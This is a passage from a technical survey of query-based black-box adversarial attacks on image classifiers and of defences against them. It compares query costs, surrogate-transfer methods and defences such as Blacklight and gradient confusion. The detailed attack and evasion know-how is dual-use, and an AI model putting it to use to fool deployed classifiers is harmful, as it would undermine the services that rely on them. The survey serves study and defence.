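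Large steps also help when a classifier's gradients are misleading (gradient masking). Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an adversarially trained digit classifier, with an L2 limit of 2.5 and 10,000 queries. Its accuracy fell to 75.8% under SimBA, 32.4% under Bandits and 2.4% under Square Attack. A white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced it only to 36.0%.

### Why shapes compete with a pixel ranking

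Square Attack learns nothing about which pixels matter, and an ablation on ResNet-50 shows how much it gains from grouping them. Every version below changed the same number of pixels per step, started from the same stripes and fooled the classifier on every image:

| Pixels changed in a step | Direction of change | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each value | 401 | 48 |
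| Scattered | One per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each value | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One per colour | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the pixels into a square and moving them together cut the average by 82%.

One reason is that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes. Suppose four adjacent grey pixels have slopes of −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and 0.2. Raising all four by epsilon lowers the loss by 2.5 × epsilon, and an attacker needs at most two queries to find that out. Testing the pixels separately lowers the loss by 2.9 × epsilon but takes up to eight queries, so testing them as a group achieves 86% of the reduction with a quarter of the maximum number of queries.

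Andriushchenko and colleagues give another reason, which applies to convolutional networks. The first layer of such a network reads small patches, say 3 by 3 pixels, and responds most strongly when a whole patch changes. Sixteen pixels completely cover four of these patches when arranged as a 4 by 4 square but none when arranged as a 2 by 8 strip, and scattered pixels rarely cover any.

Tiles help gradient estimation because of the √(m/d) rule. Tiles with sides of k pixels leave k² times fewer values to estimate, so the same number of queries gives a cosine k times higher. The attacker loses some of this gain because the tiled gradient differs from the true one. If the cosine between the tiled and true gradients is c, the net gain is a factor of k × c, so tiles of 6 by 6 pixels help whenever c is above one sixth. *Prior Convictions* found that c stays fairly high even for large tiles.

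The same paper contains evidence against ranking single pixels in a dense attack. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of Inception-v3 were not sparse, as no small group of entries held most of their squared length. The possible gain from changing an input value by epsilon depends on the slope, not its square, and slopes are spread even more evenly than their squares. So an attacker who may change every pixel has to change very many of them to get most of the possible effect, and testing them one at a time is slow even with a perfect ranking.

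ZOO favored regions that had already changed a lot and also used a smaller search space, and here too the space mattered more. Chen and colleagues searched over a small image that grew during the attack, and they tested the parts of the method on one difficult image, a bagel that the classifier had to call a grand piano. The full attack first succeeded at step 15,227, which was 12.5% fewer steps than the 17,403 it needed without the preference for certain regions. The attack failed without the gradual growth from a small image.

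Shapes also have limits. The bagel attack failed at 32 by 32, even when any wrong class counted as success, because its changes were too coarse. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded 96.5% of the time when it added waves and 100% of the time when it changed single values. Sparse attacks can't use large shapes, since a limit of 50 pixels allows only one 7 by 7 square. Choosing individual pixels well should therefore matter more in sparse attacks than in dense ones.

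### How the counting rule changes the winner

Comparisons between these attacks depend on what happens to the failures. Suppose attacks A and B each try five images with a cap of 1,000 queries:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 200 | failed | failed |
| B | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 |

| Rule | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over successes | 133 | 400 | A |
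| Average over images both fooled | 133 | 300 | A |
| Median, with failures ranked last | 200 | 300 | A |
| Average, failures counted as 1,000 | 480 | 400 | B |
| Same, with the cap lowered to 700 | 360 | 400 | A |

Averaging only over successes makes an attack look more efficient if it fails on hard images. The fourth rule counts each failure as if it had used exactly the capped number of queries. The result is called a censored mean because the true number for a failed image is known only to exceed the cap. The penalty for failure therefore depends on the cap, as the last row shows. The median doesn't depend on the cap as long as the attack fools more than half of the images, but it doesn't show how bad the worst cases are.

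B is better for an attacker who has to fool the classifier on one particular image, because it always succeeds. If any image will do, A is better. Stopping A after 200 queries on each image gives three successes for 800 queries, or about 267 per success, while B needs 400 per success.

Most papers on these attacks average over successes only, including the RIBA comparison by Krone and colleagues, in which Square Attack had the lower mean on a transformer and RIBA the lower median. Charging failures at 10,000 reverses the order in two published comparisons on Inception-v3:

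| Attack | Success rate | Average over successes | Failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| Bandits without tiles | 88.4% | 1,781 | 2,734 |
| SimBA with waves, L2 limit | 64.5% | 651 | 3,970 |
| Square Attack, L2 limit | 92.9% | 1,100 | 1,732 |

In the second pair, SimBA looks faster because it failed on more than a third of the images. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages using only the images on which Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack all succeeded. On those images, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA averaged 647.

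Which version of SimBA needs fewer queries also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, changing single values had the lower mean (7,899 queries, compared with 8,824 for waves), but waves had the lower median (4,854, compared with 7,038) because they are faster on most images and very slow on a few.

No rule for counting queries can correct for a badly configured baseline. In L2 attacks on ResNet-50, Bandits averaged 993 queries in its own paper and 939 in the Square Attack paper, but 5,251 in the SimBA paper, where its success rate was also lower.

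### Committing to one class

An attacker can also save queries by choosing a class to aim for. If the loss depends only on the true class, the probability taken from that class may spread over hundreds of others without concentrating on any one of them. Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this class drift in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. Their method, OTS, runs an ordinary untargeted attack for a few steps, then switches to a targeted attack on the wrong class that scores highest at that point.

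They tested it in 4,500 runs: three attacks on five ImageNet classifiers with 100 images each, in three modes. Besides the plain attack and OTS, there was an "oracle" mode, which aimed from the start at the class the plain attack had eventually reached. Epsilon was 8/255. The success rates were:

| Attack | Targets | Plain | OTS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | All five | 67% | 75% | 76% |
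| SimBA | ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| Square Attack, true-class loss | All five | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Square Attack, true-class loss | ResNet-50 | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| Bandits | All five | 37% | 34% | 35% |
| Bandits | ResNet-50 | 25% | 24% | 25% |

The choice of target class matters. On ResNet-50, aiming at a random wrong class reduced SimBA's success rate to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%, well below the rates of the plain attacks. Switching after 5 steps rather than 500 made no significant difference. For SimBA, aiming at the original image's runner-up class worked about as well.

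With each failed attack counted at the step cap, OTS reduced the average number of steps by 30% for Square Attack, from 1,076 to 759, but by only 5% for SimBA, from 5,426 to 5,164. A SimBA step takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries. Plain Bandits averaged 3,254 steps, lower than SimBA even though it succeeded far less often, because its failures were counted as 5,000 steps and SimBA's as 10,000.

Tariolle and Yger count one query per step for Bandits, although the original attack uses two. Their result for Bandits is also hard to interpret because the attack succeeded on only 25% of ResNet-50 images, compared with 98.6% in the Square Attack paper. The Square Attack paper used a larger epsilon, 0.05 instead of 0.031, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

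OTS had to run on a weakened Square Attack to show a benefit. The standard version uses the margin loss, which already follows the strongest wrong class. On ResNet-50 with up to 15,000 steps, the success rates and median steps were:

| Loss | Without OTS | With OTS |
|---|---|---|
| True class only | 85.0%, median 335 | 98.0%, median 756 |
| Margin | 98.7%, median 366 | 98.7%, median 396 |

Tariolle and Yger attribute the higher median of 756 queries to hard images on which only OTS succeeded. But adding 13 slow successes to 85 others moves the median up by only about six places when the successes are ranked by query count, so OTS probably needed more queries on some of the easier images as well.

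They argue that the margin loss can't replace OTS everywhere because it needs the logits. But an attacker who sees probabilities can take their logarithms instead, as ZOO and RIBA do. For score-based attacks, the simpler remedy is therefore to use the margin loss, as GreedyPixel and Adversarial Agents already do. RFPAR rewards its policy mainly for lowering the true class's probability, so it might gain from either OTS or the margin loss. The OTS experiments don't test this, because none of the three attacks they cover learns which pixels to change.

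### The attacks side by side

The table below covers untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image, except GreedyPixel and BruSLeAttack, which could use up to 20,000.

| Attack | Target | Limit | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bounded dense** | | | | |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | epsilon 0.05 | 100% | 73 |
| Bandits | ResNet-50 | epsilon 0.05 | 98.6% | 727 |
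| GreedyPixel | ResNet-50 | epsilon 0.063 | 97.5% | 5,040 |
| Square Attack | Inception-v3 | epsilon 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 |
| Bandits | Inception-v3 | epsilon 0.05 | 96.6% | 957 |
| SimBA | Inception-v3 | epsilon 0.05 | 84.8% | 1,567 |
| **L2 limit** | | | | |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | L2 distance 5 | 99.3% | 616 |
| SimBA with waves | ResNet-50 | L2 distance 5 | 87.3% | 582 |
| **Sparse** | | | | |
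| BruSLeAttack | ResNet-50 | 50 pixels | 98.0% | 913 |

Among the bounded dense attacks, GreedyPixel needed about 70 times as many queries as Square Attack, even though it used a surrogate model to rank pixels and had a slightly larger epsilon. The figures come from separate papers with different test images, and GreedyPixel's average may include failed attacks. Even if that average counts each failure as 20,000 queries, the successful attacks averaged about 4,660. GreedyPixel can test nine pixels in 73 queries, while one of Square Attack's first squares changes 2,500 pixels.

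GreedyPixel's extra queries let it change fewer pixels. After 5,040 queries it has changed at most 630 pixels, or 1.3% of the image, whereas Square Attack changes almost every pixel. An attacker who is free to change the whole image has little reason to use the extra queries.

The SimBA, Square Attack and OTS papers don't test any attack that ranks pixels with a surrogate, so they don't compare their methods directly with GreedyPixel. Among policies trained across many images, only Adversarial Agents and RLAB are compared directly with Square Attack, and neither comparison is good evidence that trained policies need fewer queries.

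The sparse row can't be compared with the dense ones because they use different kinds of limits, and no version of Square Attack or Bandits here respects a pixel limit. The relevant comparison for BruSLeAttack is with Sparse-RS, the random search that swaps single pixels. BruSLeAttack's learned record of useful pixels gave it a real advantage over Sparse-RS, but a much smaller one than squares give over scattered pixels.

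## Query budgets against transfer from a local model

An attacker with a good enough surrogate may need only one query, because a transfer attack sends the target a finished adversarial image. If the target still classifies the image correctly, the attacker has learned almost nothing about what to change. Many surrogate-based attacks therefore also use the target's outputs.

### Why adversarial images transfer

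Suppose the attacker moves every value by epsilon in the direction that lowers the surrogate's margin loss. If the target's loss is roughly linear over such a small change, it falls by

drop in the target's loss = ε × Σ sign(g_s,i) × g_i,

where g_s,i is the surrogate's slope at value i and g_i is the target's. A value helps the attack if the two slopes have the same sign and works against it if they don't. An invented image with four grey pixels shows the effect:

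| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's slope | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Target's slope | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Attacker's change | −ε | −ε | +ε | −ε |
| Effect on the target's loss | −3ε | +2ε | −ε | −ε |

The loss falls by 3ε, but using the target's own gradient would have lowered it by 7ε. If the image starts with a margin of 5ε, the transfer attack fails because of one pixel, and the attacker can't tell which one from the target's reply.

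Two classifiers have similar slopes if they have learned similar features and arranged them similarly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves that if the internal representations of two models differ only by a rotation or reflection, the same changes to the input are optimal against both. In its experiments, 98% of attacks transferred between networks when correlations across the whole data set led the networks to arrange features alike, compared with 5% when the data was uncorrelated.

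Classifiers can assign the same label to an image while relying on different parts of it. In one example from *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), a ResNet-18 focused on a snake's belly, while a Swin transformer focused on its head and tail.

Architecture is a poor guide to which models are alike. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer between 12 ordinary ImageNet classifiers from four families. Adversarial images transferred fairly well within each family, but they also transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. The type of training mattered more. In one test, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, ahead of an ordinary ResNet-50. *BlackboxBench* found that adversarially trained models respond mainly to spatial frequencies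 (fine or coarse patterns) that ordinary models ignore.

Other studies disagree about adversarially trained surrogates. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that they weaken attacks on ordinary targets, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found weak transfer everywhere except among adversarially trained classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on these surrogates transfer well to many kinds of target, because the surrogates rely on whole objects, which most classifiers also use. Differences in the strength of the adversarial training may explain part of the disagreement.

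Transfer also depends on the attack method. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on programs that recognise faked images. Transfer depended more on a shared architecture for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other.

### Following the surrogate's gradient

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, argue that most attacks rely too little on transfer. Their own attack, GFCS, works as follows:

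1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and take a step of fixed length along it.
2. Query the target and keep the step if the margin loss fell. Otherwise try the opposite step.
3. If neither helps, mix the surrogate's gradients for all the classes with random weights and try a step along the mixture, both ways. Repeat with new mixtures until one helps.
4. Return to step 1 with the new image.

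The mixtures in step 3 align with the target's gradient much better than random noise does. An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 values, but the mixtures vary in at most 1,000 independent ways, one for each class. If the gradient lay entirely within that smaller space, the √(m/d) rule implies that a random mixture would typically be about 16 times better aligned with it than random noise.

Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 images per target with up to 10,000 queries each, using an ordinary ResNet-152 as the surrogate:

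| Target | Median queries | Success rate | Success with step 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.9% | 75.9% |
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.3% |

The gradient alone was enough for many images, and the mixtures worked on most of the others. More surrogates also helped. With four instead of one, the gradient-only version succeeded on 80.2% of images against Inception-v3. Lord and colleagues left out averages because a few very long attacks would dominate them.

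The GFCS paper also tested whether the attack needs a surrogate while it runs. Many adversarial examples were collected in advance, and SimBA tried their most common directions of change in order. This did no better than SimBA's ordinary wave patterns, and GFCS was far more efficient than either. The surrogate helps so much because it gives a new direction for each image and step, which a fixed list can't.

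### GreedyPixel against transfer attacks

The results look very different in the GreedyPixel paper. Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with three pure transfer attacks (DeCoW, OPS and GAA) and with two attacks that combine a surrogate with queries, GFCS and SQBA. SQBA is a label-only attack. Epsilon was 4/255 and the cap was 20,000 queries. The success rates on ImageNet were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT | VGG-19 |
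|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoW | 8.0% | 3.8% | 36.6% |
| OPS | 16.1% | 6.4% | 48.4% |
| GAA | 19.5% | 9.0% | 47.6% |
| SQBA | 21.6% | 9.6% | 50.1% |
| GFCS | 42.2% | 24.0% | 71.5% |
| GreedyPixel | 60.0% | 37.8% | 84.7% |

GreedyPixel came first on every target, but the surrogate put its rivals at a disadvantage. All the attacks used the same adversarially trained ConvNeXt as a surrogate for normally trained targets, a kind of pairing for which Zheng and colleagues found extremely low transfer. This mismatch made DeCoW and SQBA fail, although both attacks worked as intended. When Wang and colleagues used the target ResNet-50 as its own surrogate, DeCoW's success rate rose from 8.0% to 94.9% and SQBA's from 21.6% to 99.6%.

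The mismatch probably also explains most of the fall in GFCS's success rate on ResNet-50, from 99.9% in its own paper to 42.2%. The limit on changes was also tighter, since moving every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of 6.1, and Lord and colleagues allowed about 12. But when they repeated their test with a limit of 5, GFCS still needed the fewest queries on most images.

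Better-matched surrogates also make pure transfer much stronger. Zheng and colleagues tried combining two methods at a time, and the best combination fooled the target models on 78.5% of images, averaged across targets. It computed gradients on many transformed copies of each image and combined the outputs of several surrogates.

The comparison also omits Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, so a poor one can't weaken it. Zheng and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on 31% of images with an epsilon of 1/255, a quarter of the limit in the GreedyPixel tests. Without a comparison to Square Attack, the results don't support Wang and colleagues' description of GreedyPixel as the strongest black-box attack to date.

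### What a success cost

On ResNet-50, GFCS averaged 12,217 queries and GreedyPixel 13,152, so they appear to need about the same number. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they count failures, but judging from their other figures, they seem to count each one as roughly the full query cap.

GreedyPixel's average query counts must include failed attacks. Raising its cap from 50,000 to 100,000 queries increased its success rate from 89.2% to 98.1% and its average from 19,598 to 21,816 queries. Each additional success must have taken more than 50,000 queries, so if the averages covered only successes, the new one would be at least 22,356. Counting each failure as using the full cap fits the averages at all five caps tested.

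If the same rule holds for the comparison, subtracting 20,000 queries for every failure gives the average cost of a success:

| Target | Attack | Reported average | Implied average per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | GFCS | 12,217 | 1,560 |
| ResNet-50 | GreedyPixel | 13,152 | 8,590 |
| ViT | GFCS | 15,769 | 2,370 |
| ViT | GreedyPixel | 16,096 | 9,670 |
| VGG-19 | GFCS | 6,198 | 700 |
| VGG-19 | GreedyPixel | 6,662 | 4,250 |

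When GFCS succeeded, it used on average between a sixth and a quarter as many queries as GreedyPixel, even with a badly matched surrogate. However, the two averages cover different images, and GreedyPixel's average includes some images on which GFCS failed.

The same calculation for SQBA leaves almost no queries for its successful attacks. On ResNet-50, it assigns slightly more queries to the failed attacks than SQBA used in total, so those attacks must have stopped just short of the cap. Nearly all of the successful attacks must have taken only a few queries, probably because the surrogate's first suggestion worked.

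An attacker could combine the two approaches by starting with GFCS and then switching to GreedyPixel. If GFCS averaged 1,560 queries per success on ResNet-50, at least half of its successes took no more than 3,120 queries. Switching at that point would leave almost 17,000 queries for GreedyPixel, enough to try about 2,100 of the 50,176 pixels instead of 2,500.

### How much the pixel order adds

Wang and colleagues also ran GreedyPixel with its pixels in random order, which shows how much of its success comes from the surrogate:

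| Pixel order | CIFAR-10: queries | ImageNet: queries | ImageNet: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,220 | 14,149 | 54.9% |
| Surrogate's gradient | 1,997 | 13,152 | 60.0% |
| Target's own gradient | 1,510 | 7,826 | 86.1% |

Using the surrogate to order the pixels reduced the average number of queries by 10% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, compared with 32% and 45% using the target's own gradient. Ranking pixels can therefore save many queries, but this surrogate achieved only about a third of the target gradient's saving on CIFAR-10 and a sixth on ImageNet. Two other adversarially trained surrogates did slightly worse on each dataset.

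GreedyPixel succeeded on more ResNet-50 images than GFCS even when it tested pixels in random order, so its lead comes mostly from testing eight versions of every pixel on the target and only slightly from the surrogate.

### LeBA corrects its surrogate

LeBA, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, a NeurIPS 2020 paper, uses its surrogate in three ways. It starts from SimBA and makes these changes:

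- It picks pixels with probabilities proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient, and spreads each change over the neighbouring pixels.
- At regular intervals, it runs a ten-step transfer attack from the current image and uses one query to check whether the result is better.
- It trains the surrogate on the target's replies while the attack runs.

The training uses the fact that each reply reveals something about the target's gradient. If a change Δ takes the true class's probability from p to p′, the surrogate's gradient g_s should satisfy

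g_s · Δ ≈ γ × (log p′ − log p),

where g_s is the gradient of the logarithm of the surrogate's own probability, and γ corrects for a general difference in scale between the two models. Suppose a query lowers the target's log-probability by 0.30 and γ is 1, but the surrogate's gradient predicts a fall of only 0.10. Training then adjusts the surrogate's weights so that its gradient predicts a larger fall. A second term in the training brings the surrogate's probabilities closer to the target's.

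Yang and colleagues published results for each stage, using an ordinary ResNet-152 as the surrogate and an L2 limit of 16.4. The averages cover successful attacks, which made up at least 97.8% of the total in every case:

| Version | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, no surrogate | 875 | 874 | 423 |
| With the surrogate's pixel order | 725 | 717 | 366 |
| With transfer steps as well | 296 | 187 | 166 |
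| With surrogate training as well (LeBA) | 244 | 179 | 146 |
| Square Attack | 352 | 401 | 142 |

The pixel order saved 14% to 18% of the queries, a modest gain like GreedyPixel's. Adding the transfer steps saved another 55% to 74%. Without them, the attack needed far more queries than Square Attack. The transfer method alone fooled Inception-v3 on 49% of images, so one transfer step may have been enough for many images.

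Training the surrogate saved between 5% and 18% more. Some of that benefit carried over to new images. Training on 1,000 images reduced the average number of queries on 1,000 others from 183 to 151 against Inception-v3, but only from 99 to 96 against VGG-16. The benefit also depends on the starting surrogate. When that was VGG-16, training made almost no difference to the number of queries against Inception-v3 (337 without it and 338 with it).

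### TREMBA searches in a learned space

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, used a surrogate to decide which changes the search can make at all. Their attack, TREMBA, trains two connected networks in advance. An encoder condenses the image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D turns the list into a change to the image:

δ = ε × tanh(D(z)).

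The networks train on the surrogate until their changes fool it. During the attack, TREMBA starts from the encoder's z for the new image and uses the gradient estimator NES to search for a better one. z has far fewer numbers to adjust than the image, and each one controls a pattern that worked against the surrogate. AutoZOOM's autoencoder, by contrast, learns only to reproduce images, so its search space contains many patterns that don't fool any classifier.

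Huang and Zhang tested this on handwritten digits with an epsilon of 0.2. Their averages add a penalty of 50,000 queries for each success by which an attack fell short of the best one:

| Target | NES | NES from a transferred image | AutoZOOM | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the surrogate | 4,380 | 2,113 | 5,874 | 1,064 |
| Different convolutional network | 5,428 | 4,691 | 2,645 | 1,359 |
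| Fully connected network | 1,183 | 818 | 823 | 470 |

Starting NES from a transferred image cut queries by half when the target had the same design as the surrogate, but by only 14% on the other convolutional network. TREMBA cut them by about 75% on both and by 60% on the fully connected network. A learned search space may therefore be less sensitive to differences between the models than a starting image is, although digits are an easy test. However, Lord and colleagues point out that targeted attacks with TREMBA need a separately trained pair of networks for every target class.

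### MCG generates the first attempt

Among the trained generators, MCG came closest to GreedyPixel's success rate on CIFAR-10. In Wang and colleagues' tests, again with an adversarially trained surrogate, it succeeded on 99.5% of images with an average of 745 queries, compared with 100% and 1,997 for GreedyPixel. But MCG's changes were easier to see. In the user study, 8 of its 50 images passed as unchanged, compared with 47 for GreedyPixel. MCG has no matching ImageNet result because its code for that dataset wasn't available.

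Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, designed MCG to learn from one attack to the next. The generator takes an image and produces random changes that are likely to fool a classifier. During training, it practises on a surrogate, taking a few learning steps on each image separately. Its starting weights then move a little toward the average result:

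φ ← φ + β × average of (φ_i − φ),

where φ_i are the weights after practising on image i and β sets the size of the move. The goal is a set of weights that needs only a few steps to adapt to any new image. None of this practice uses queries to the target.

During an attack, MCG updates the surrogate's last three layers using the target's earlier outputs and adapts the generator to the new image on that surrogate. It then passes a generated change to an ordinary attack as the starting point. On four CIFAR-10 targets, with an epsilon of 0.031 and an ordinary ResNet-18 as the surrogate, MCG reduced Square Attack's average query count from 166–342, depending on the target, to 30–58. The median was one query on every target, so the generator's first attempt was enough for most images and Square Attack was needed only for the rest.

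Zheng and colleagues ranked MCG first among the 16 score-based attacks in BlackboxBench and found that several other attacks that use surrogate models also beat Square Attack. Baoyuan Wu is a corresponding author of both the benchmark and the MCG paper, so the ranking isn't independent. The low query count that Wang and colleagues measured for MCG is better evidence, because they were promoting a rival attack.

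### Choosing how to use a surrogate

If the surrogate closely resembles the target, the attacker should use it for both a starting image and directions. Testing a transferred image takes one query and a gradient step takes at most two, and either can change every pixel. With ordinary targets and surrogates, the typical attack then needs only a few queries. Using such a surrogate only to order the pixels wastes most of its information, because the attacker must use queries to find directions that the surrogate could have supplied.

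A learned search space is worth the extra training if the attacker expects to attack many images and isn't sure how similar the local model is to the target. TREMBA and MCG use the target's outputs to keep searching when their first attempt fails, and neither needs target queries for its initial training.

The directions taken from a poorly matched surrogate fail on many images, but the order it gives for changing pixels can still help a little. In GreedyPixel, ordering pixels with a surrogate raised the success rate on ResNet-50 by five percentage points over a random order. An attacker who can change every pixel could drop the surrogate and use Square Attack instead.

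The attacker can find out which case applies during the attack by trying the surrogate's directions on the target and checking whether they lower its loss. This takes a few dozen queries out of a budget of 10,000 or 20,000.

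## Defences that raise the query cost

The main ways a classifier's operator can make attacks harder are limiting queries, detecting nearly identical queries, returning less informative answers, and training the classifier to resist altered images.

### Query limits

RFPAR, an attack developed by Song and colleagues, trains a small network while it runs. To defend against it, they suggest limiting users to 400 queries for convolutional networks and about 1,000 in a short period for transformers. These limits are close to RFPAR's average query counts, which were 442 to 596 on the convolutional targets and 995 on ViT-B in the longer search. But Song and colleagues don't report how many images RFPAR fools within either limit.

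A few very long attacks can raise the average query count, so an average near the query limit doesn't mean that the limit stops most attacks. When Krone and colleagues ran RIBA on Inception-v3, for example, the average was more than three times the median.

An average can still give a minimum for the number of successes within a limit. If successful attacks average 107 queries, at most 107/400, or 27%, of them can have used more than 400, because otherwise the average would be higher. The minimums in this table come from that rule or from the median:

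| Attack | Target | Query limit | Images fooled within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIBA | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 400 | at least 73% |
| RIBA | Inception-v3 | 400 | at least 49% |
| SPARC | Inception-v3 | 400 | at least 81% |
| BruSLeAttack | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 400 | at least 32% |
| RFPAR | ViT-B | 1,000 | at least 24% |
| Square Attack | ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 97.9% |

Javeri and colleagues measured the last figure directly, stopping every attack at 1,000 queries. The RFPAR figure is based on the assumption that its average covers only successful attacks.

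The suggested limits would therefore leave many untargeted attacks intact. They would do more against targeted attacks, which usually take thousands of queries.

Strict query limits would hinder honest users. A shop that uploads its catalogue may send 400 different photographs in a few minutes, and Google Cloud's default limit of 1,800 requests a minute is high enough for such customers. A limit that resets after a while only delays an attack. Limiting queries about any one picture would be fairer, but the operator would have to recognise altered versions of it.

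### Recognising near-duplicate queries

Blacklight, a detector from 2022, looks for such versions by comparing short fingerprints instead of whole images. It makes and checks a fingerprint as follows:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the list of values to cut it into overlapping segments.
3. Turn each segment into a hash, a code of fixed length that changes completely if the segment changes at all.
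4. Keep a small, fixed number of these hashes as the fingerprint.
5. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries, and flag the image if it shares enough hashes with one of them.

Suppose each window covers 20 values and the fingerprint keeps 50 hashes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows. Changing one pixel alters three values and affects at most 60 windows, or 2%, so on average about 49 of the 50 hashes stay the same. After ten pixels change, about 40 still match. Two unrelated photographs would share almost no hashes.

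Attacks that select pixels produce many such matches. GreedyPixel sends eight copies of an image that differ in only one pixel, and with a small epsilon the rounding may make all eight identical. RFPAR changes two pixels at a time on a typical ImageNet image, and BruSLeAttack keeps most of its mask from one query to the next. Each attack can send hundreds of near-copies of one image, whereas most honest users send only a few.

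Some honest users also send near-duplicates, such as video frames, bursts of photographs or repeated uploads after an error. An operator who blocks an account at the first match would block these users too. Storage is a smaller problem, since 50 hashes of 32 bytes each take 1.6 kilobytes per image, or 16 gigabytes for ten million images.

There is little evidence that these defences work against pixel-selecting attacks. The papers on RFPAR, GreedyPixel and RIBA don't include tests against a detector that stores past queries. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) counts such detectors among the practical obstacles to an attack, but also cites 2023 research in which attacks evaded them. It adds that an operator may still notice an unusual spike in queries.

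Detectors that look at each image separately have a harder task. Wang and colleagues tested one set to reject 5% of ordinary images. It flagged 8.5% of GreedyPixel's images when epsilon was 4/255 and 31.5% when the attack could change pixels by any amount.

### Less informative answers

An operator can hide the scores and return only the label. In the 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, a targeted attack then needed more than 200 times as many queries. Most of the extra queries went into reconstructing a score, which the attack did by submitting noisy copies of an image and counting how often the classifier still returned the target class.

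Later label-only attacks such as RLGPA need far fewer queries, so hiding the scores slows attacks but doesn't prevent them. Hiding the scores also removes information that honest users need, for example to send uncertain images to a human reviewer.

Rounding the scores is a milder defence, and it should most affect attacks that gain little from each pixel change. If an attack needs 500 pixel changes to close a probability margin of 0.9, each change closes 0.0018 of it on average, and rounding to two decimals hides most of these gains. If the attack needs only 20 changes, each closes 0.045 on average, which is still visible after rounding. Rounding should therefore hinder GreedyPixel with a small epsilon more than a sparse attack that changes each pixel by a large amount.

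Other defences add random noise to the image or the logits. Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a random positive number, which preserves their order and therefore the predicted label. AAA, from 2022, alters the scores so that changes that help the attack often appear to hurt it.

### Gradient confusion

The Gradient Confusion Defense, by Javeri and colleagues, chooses misleading scores deliberately instead of at random. It leaves the classifier as it is and replaces only the probabilities that the service returns. If p is the true list of probabilities and p′ the returned one, the defence tries to

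minimise ∇L · ∇L′, subject to Σ |p_k − p′_k| ≤ 0.5,

where ∇L is the gradient of the true margin loss and ∇L′ is the gradient that an attacker would infer from the returned scores. The dot product is smallest when the two point in opposite directions, so an attacker who follows the returned scores should move the wrong way.

Choosing the returned scores exactly is circular, because they determine the gradient that the defence uses to choose them. The defence therefore assumes that the altered logits respond to changes in the image as the true ones do. For ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. If another class then has the highest probability, the defence swaps that probability with the original top class's, so the predicted label never changes.

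The tests did include a sparse attack, BruSLeAttack, but only on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 target and at most 1,000 queries, the success rates were:

| Defence | BruSLeAttack | Square Attack | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 99.4% | – |
| Noise added to the image | 82.9% | 80.5% | 1% |
| Noise added to the logits | 68.6% | 64.1% | 0.6% |
| AAA | 66.8% | 43.4% | 0.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 51.8% | 47.3% | 0% |
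| Gradient confusion | 38.6% | 30.7% | 0% |

Gradient confusion gave the best protection against both attacks. But it weakened BruSLeAttack the least of the six attacks in the full CIFAR-10 test. BruSLeAttack kept 48% of its original success rate, while the others kept at most 31%. Adding noise to the image did not protect against BruSLeAttack, perhaps because faint noise is negligible compared with pixels at their minimum or maximum values.

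Gradient confusion reduced Square Attack's average number of queries per successful attack from 112 to 11, because the attack then succeeded only on the easiest images. When each failure is counted as 1,000 queries, the defence raised the average from 118 to 696 for Square Attack and from 390 to 718 for BruSLeAttack.

The reason the defence works is less clear. For very small random steps, the theory predicts that an attacker makes the wrong decision with a probability of at least θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees between the true and the inferred gradient. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, far from the 180 degrees that the defence aims for. This corresponds to about 15% wrong decisions, which seems too few to explain such a large drop in Square Attack's success. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish the cause. The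 theory also fits sparse attacks poorly, because their steps are large.

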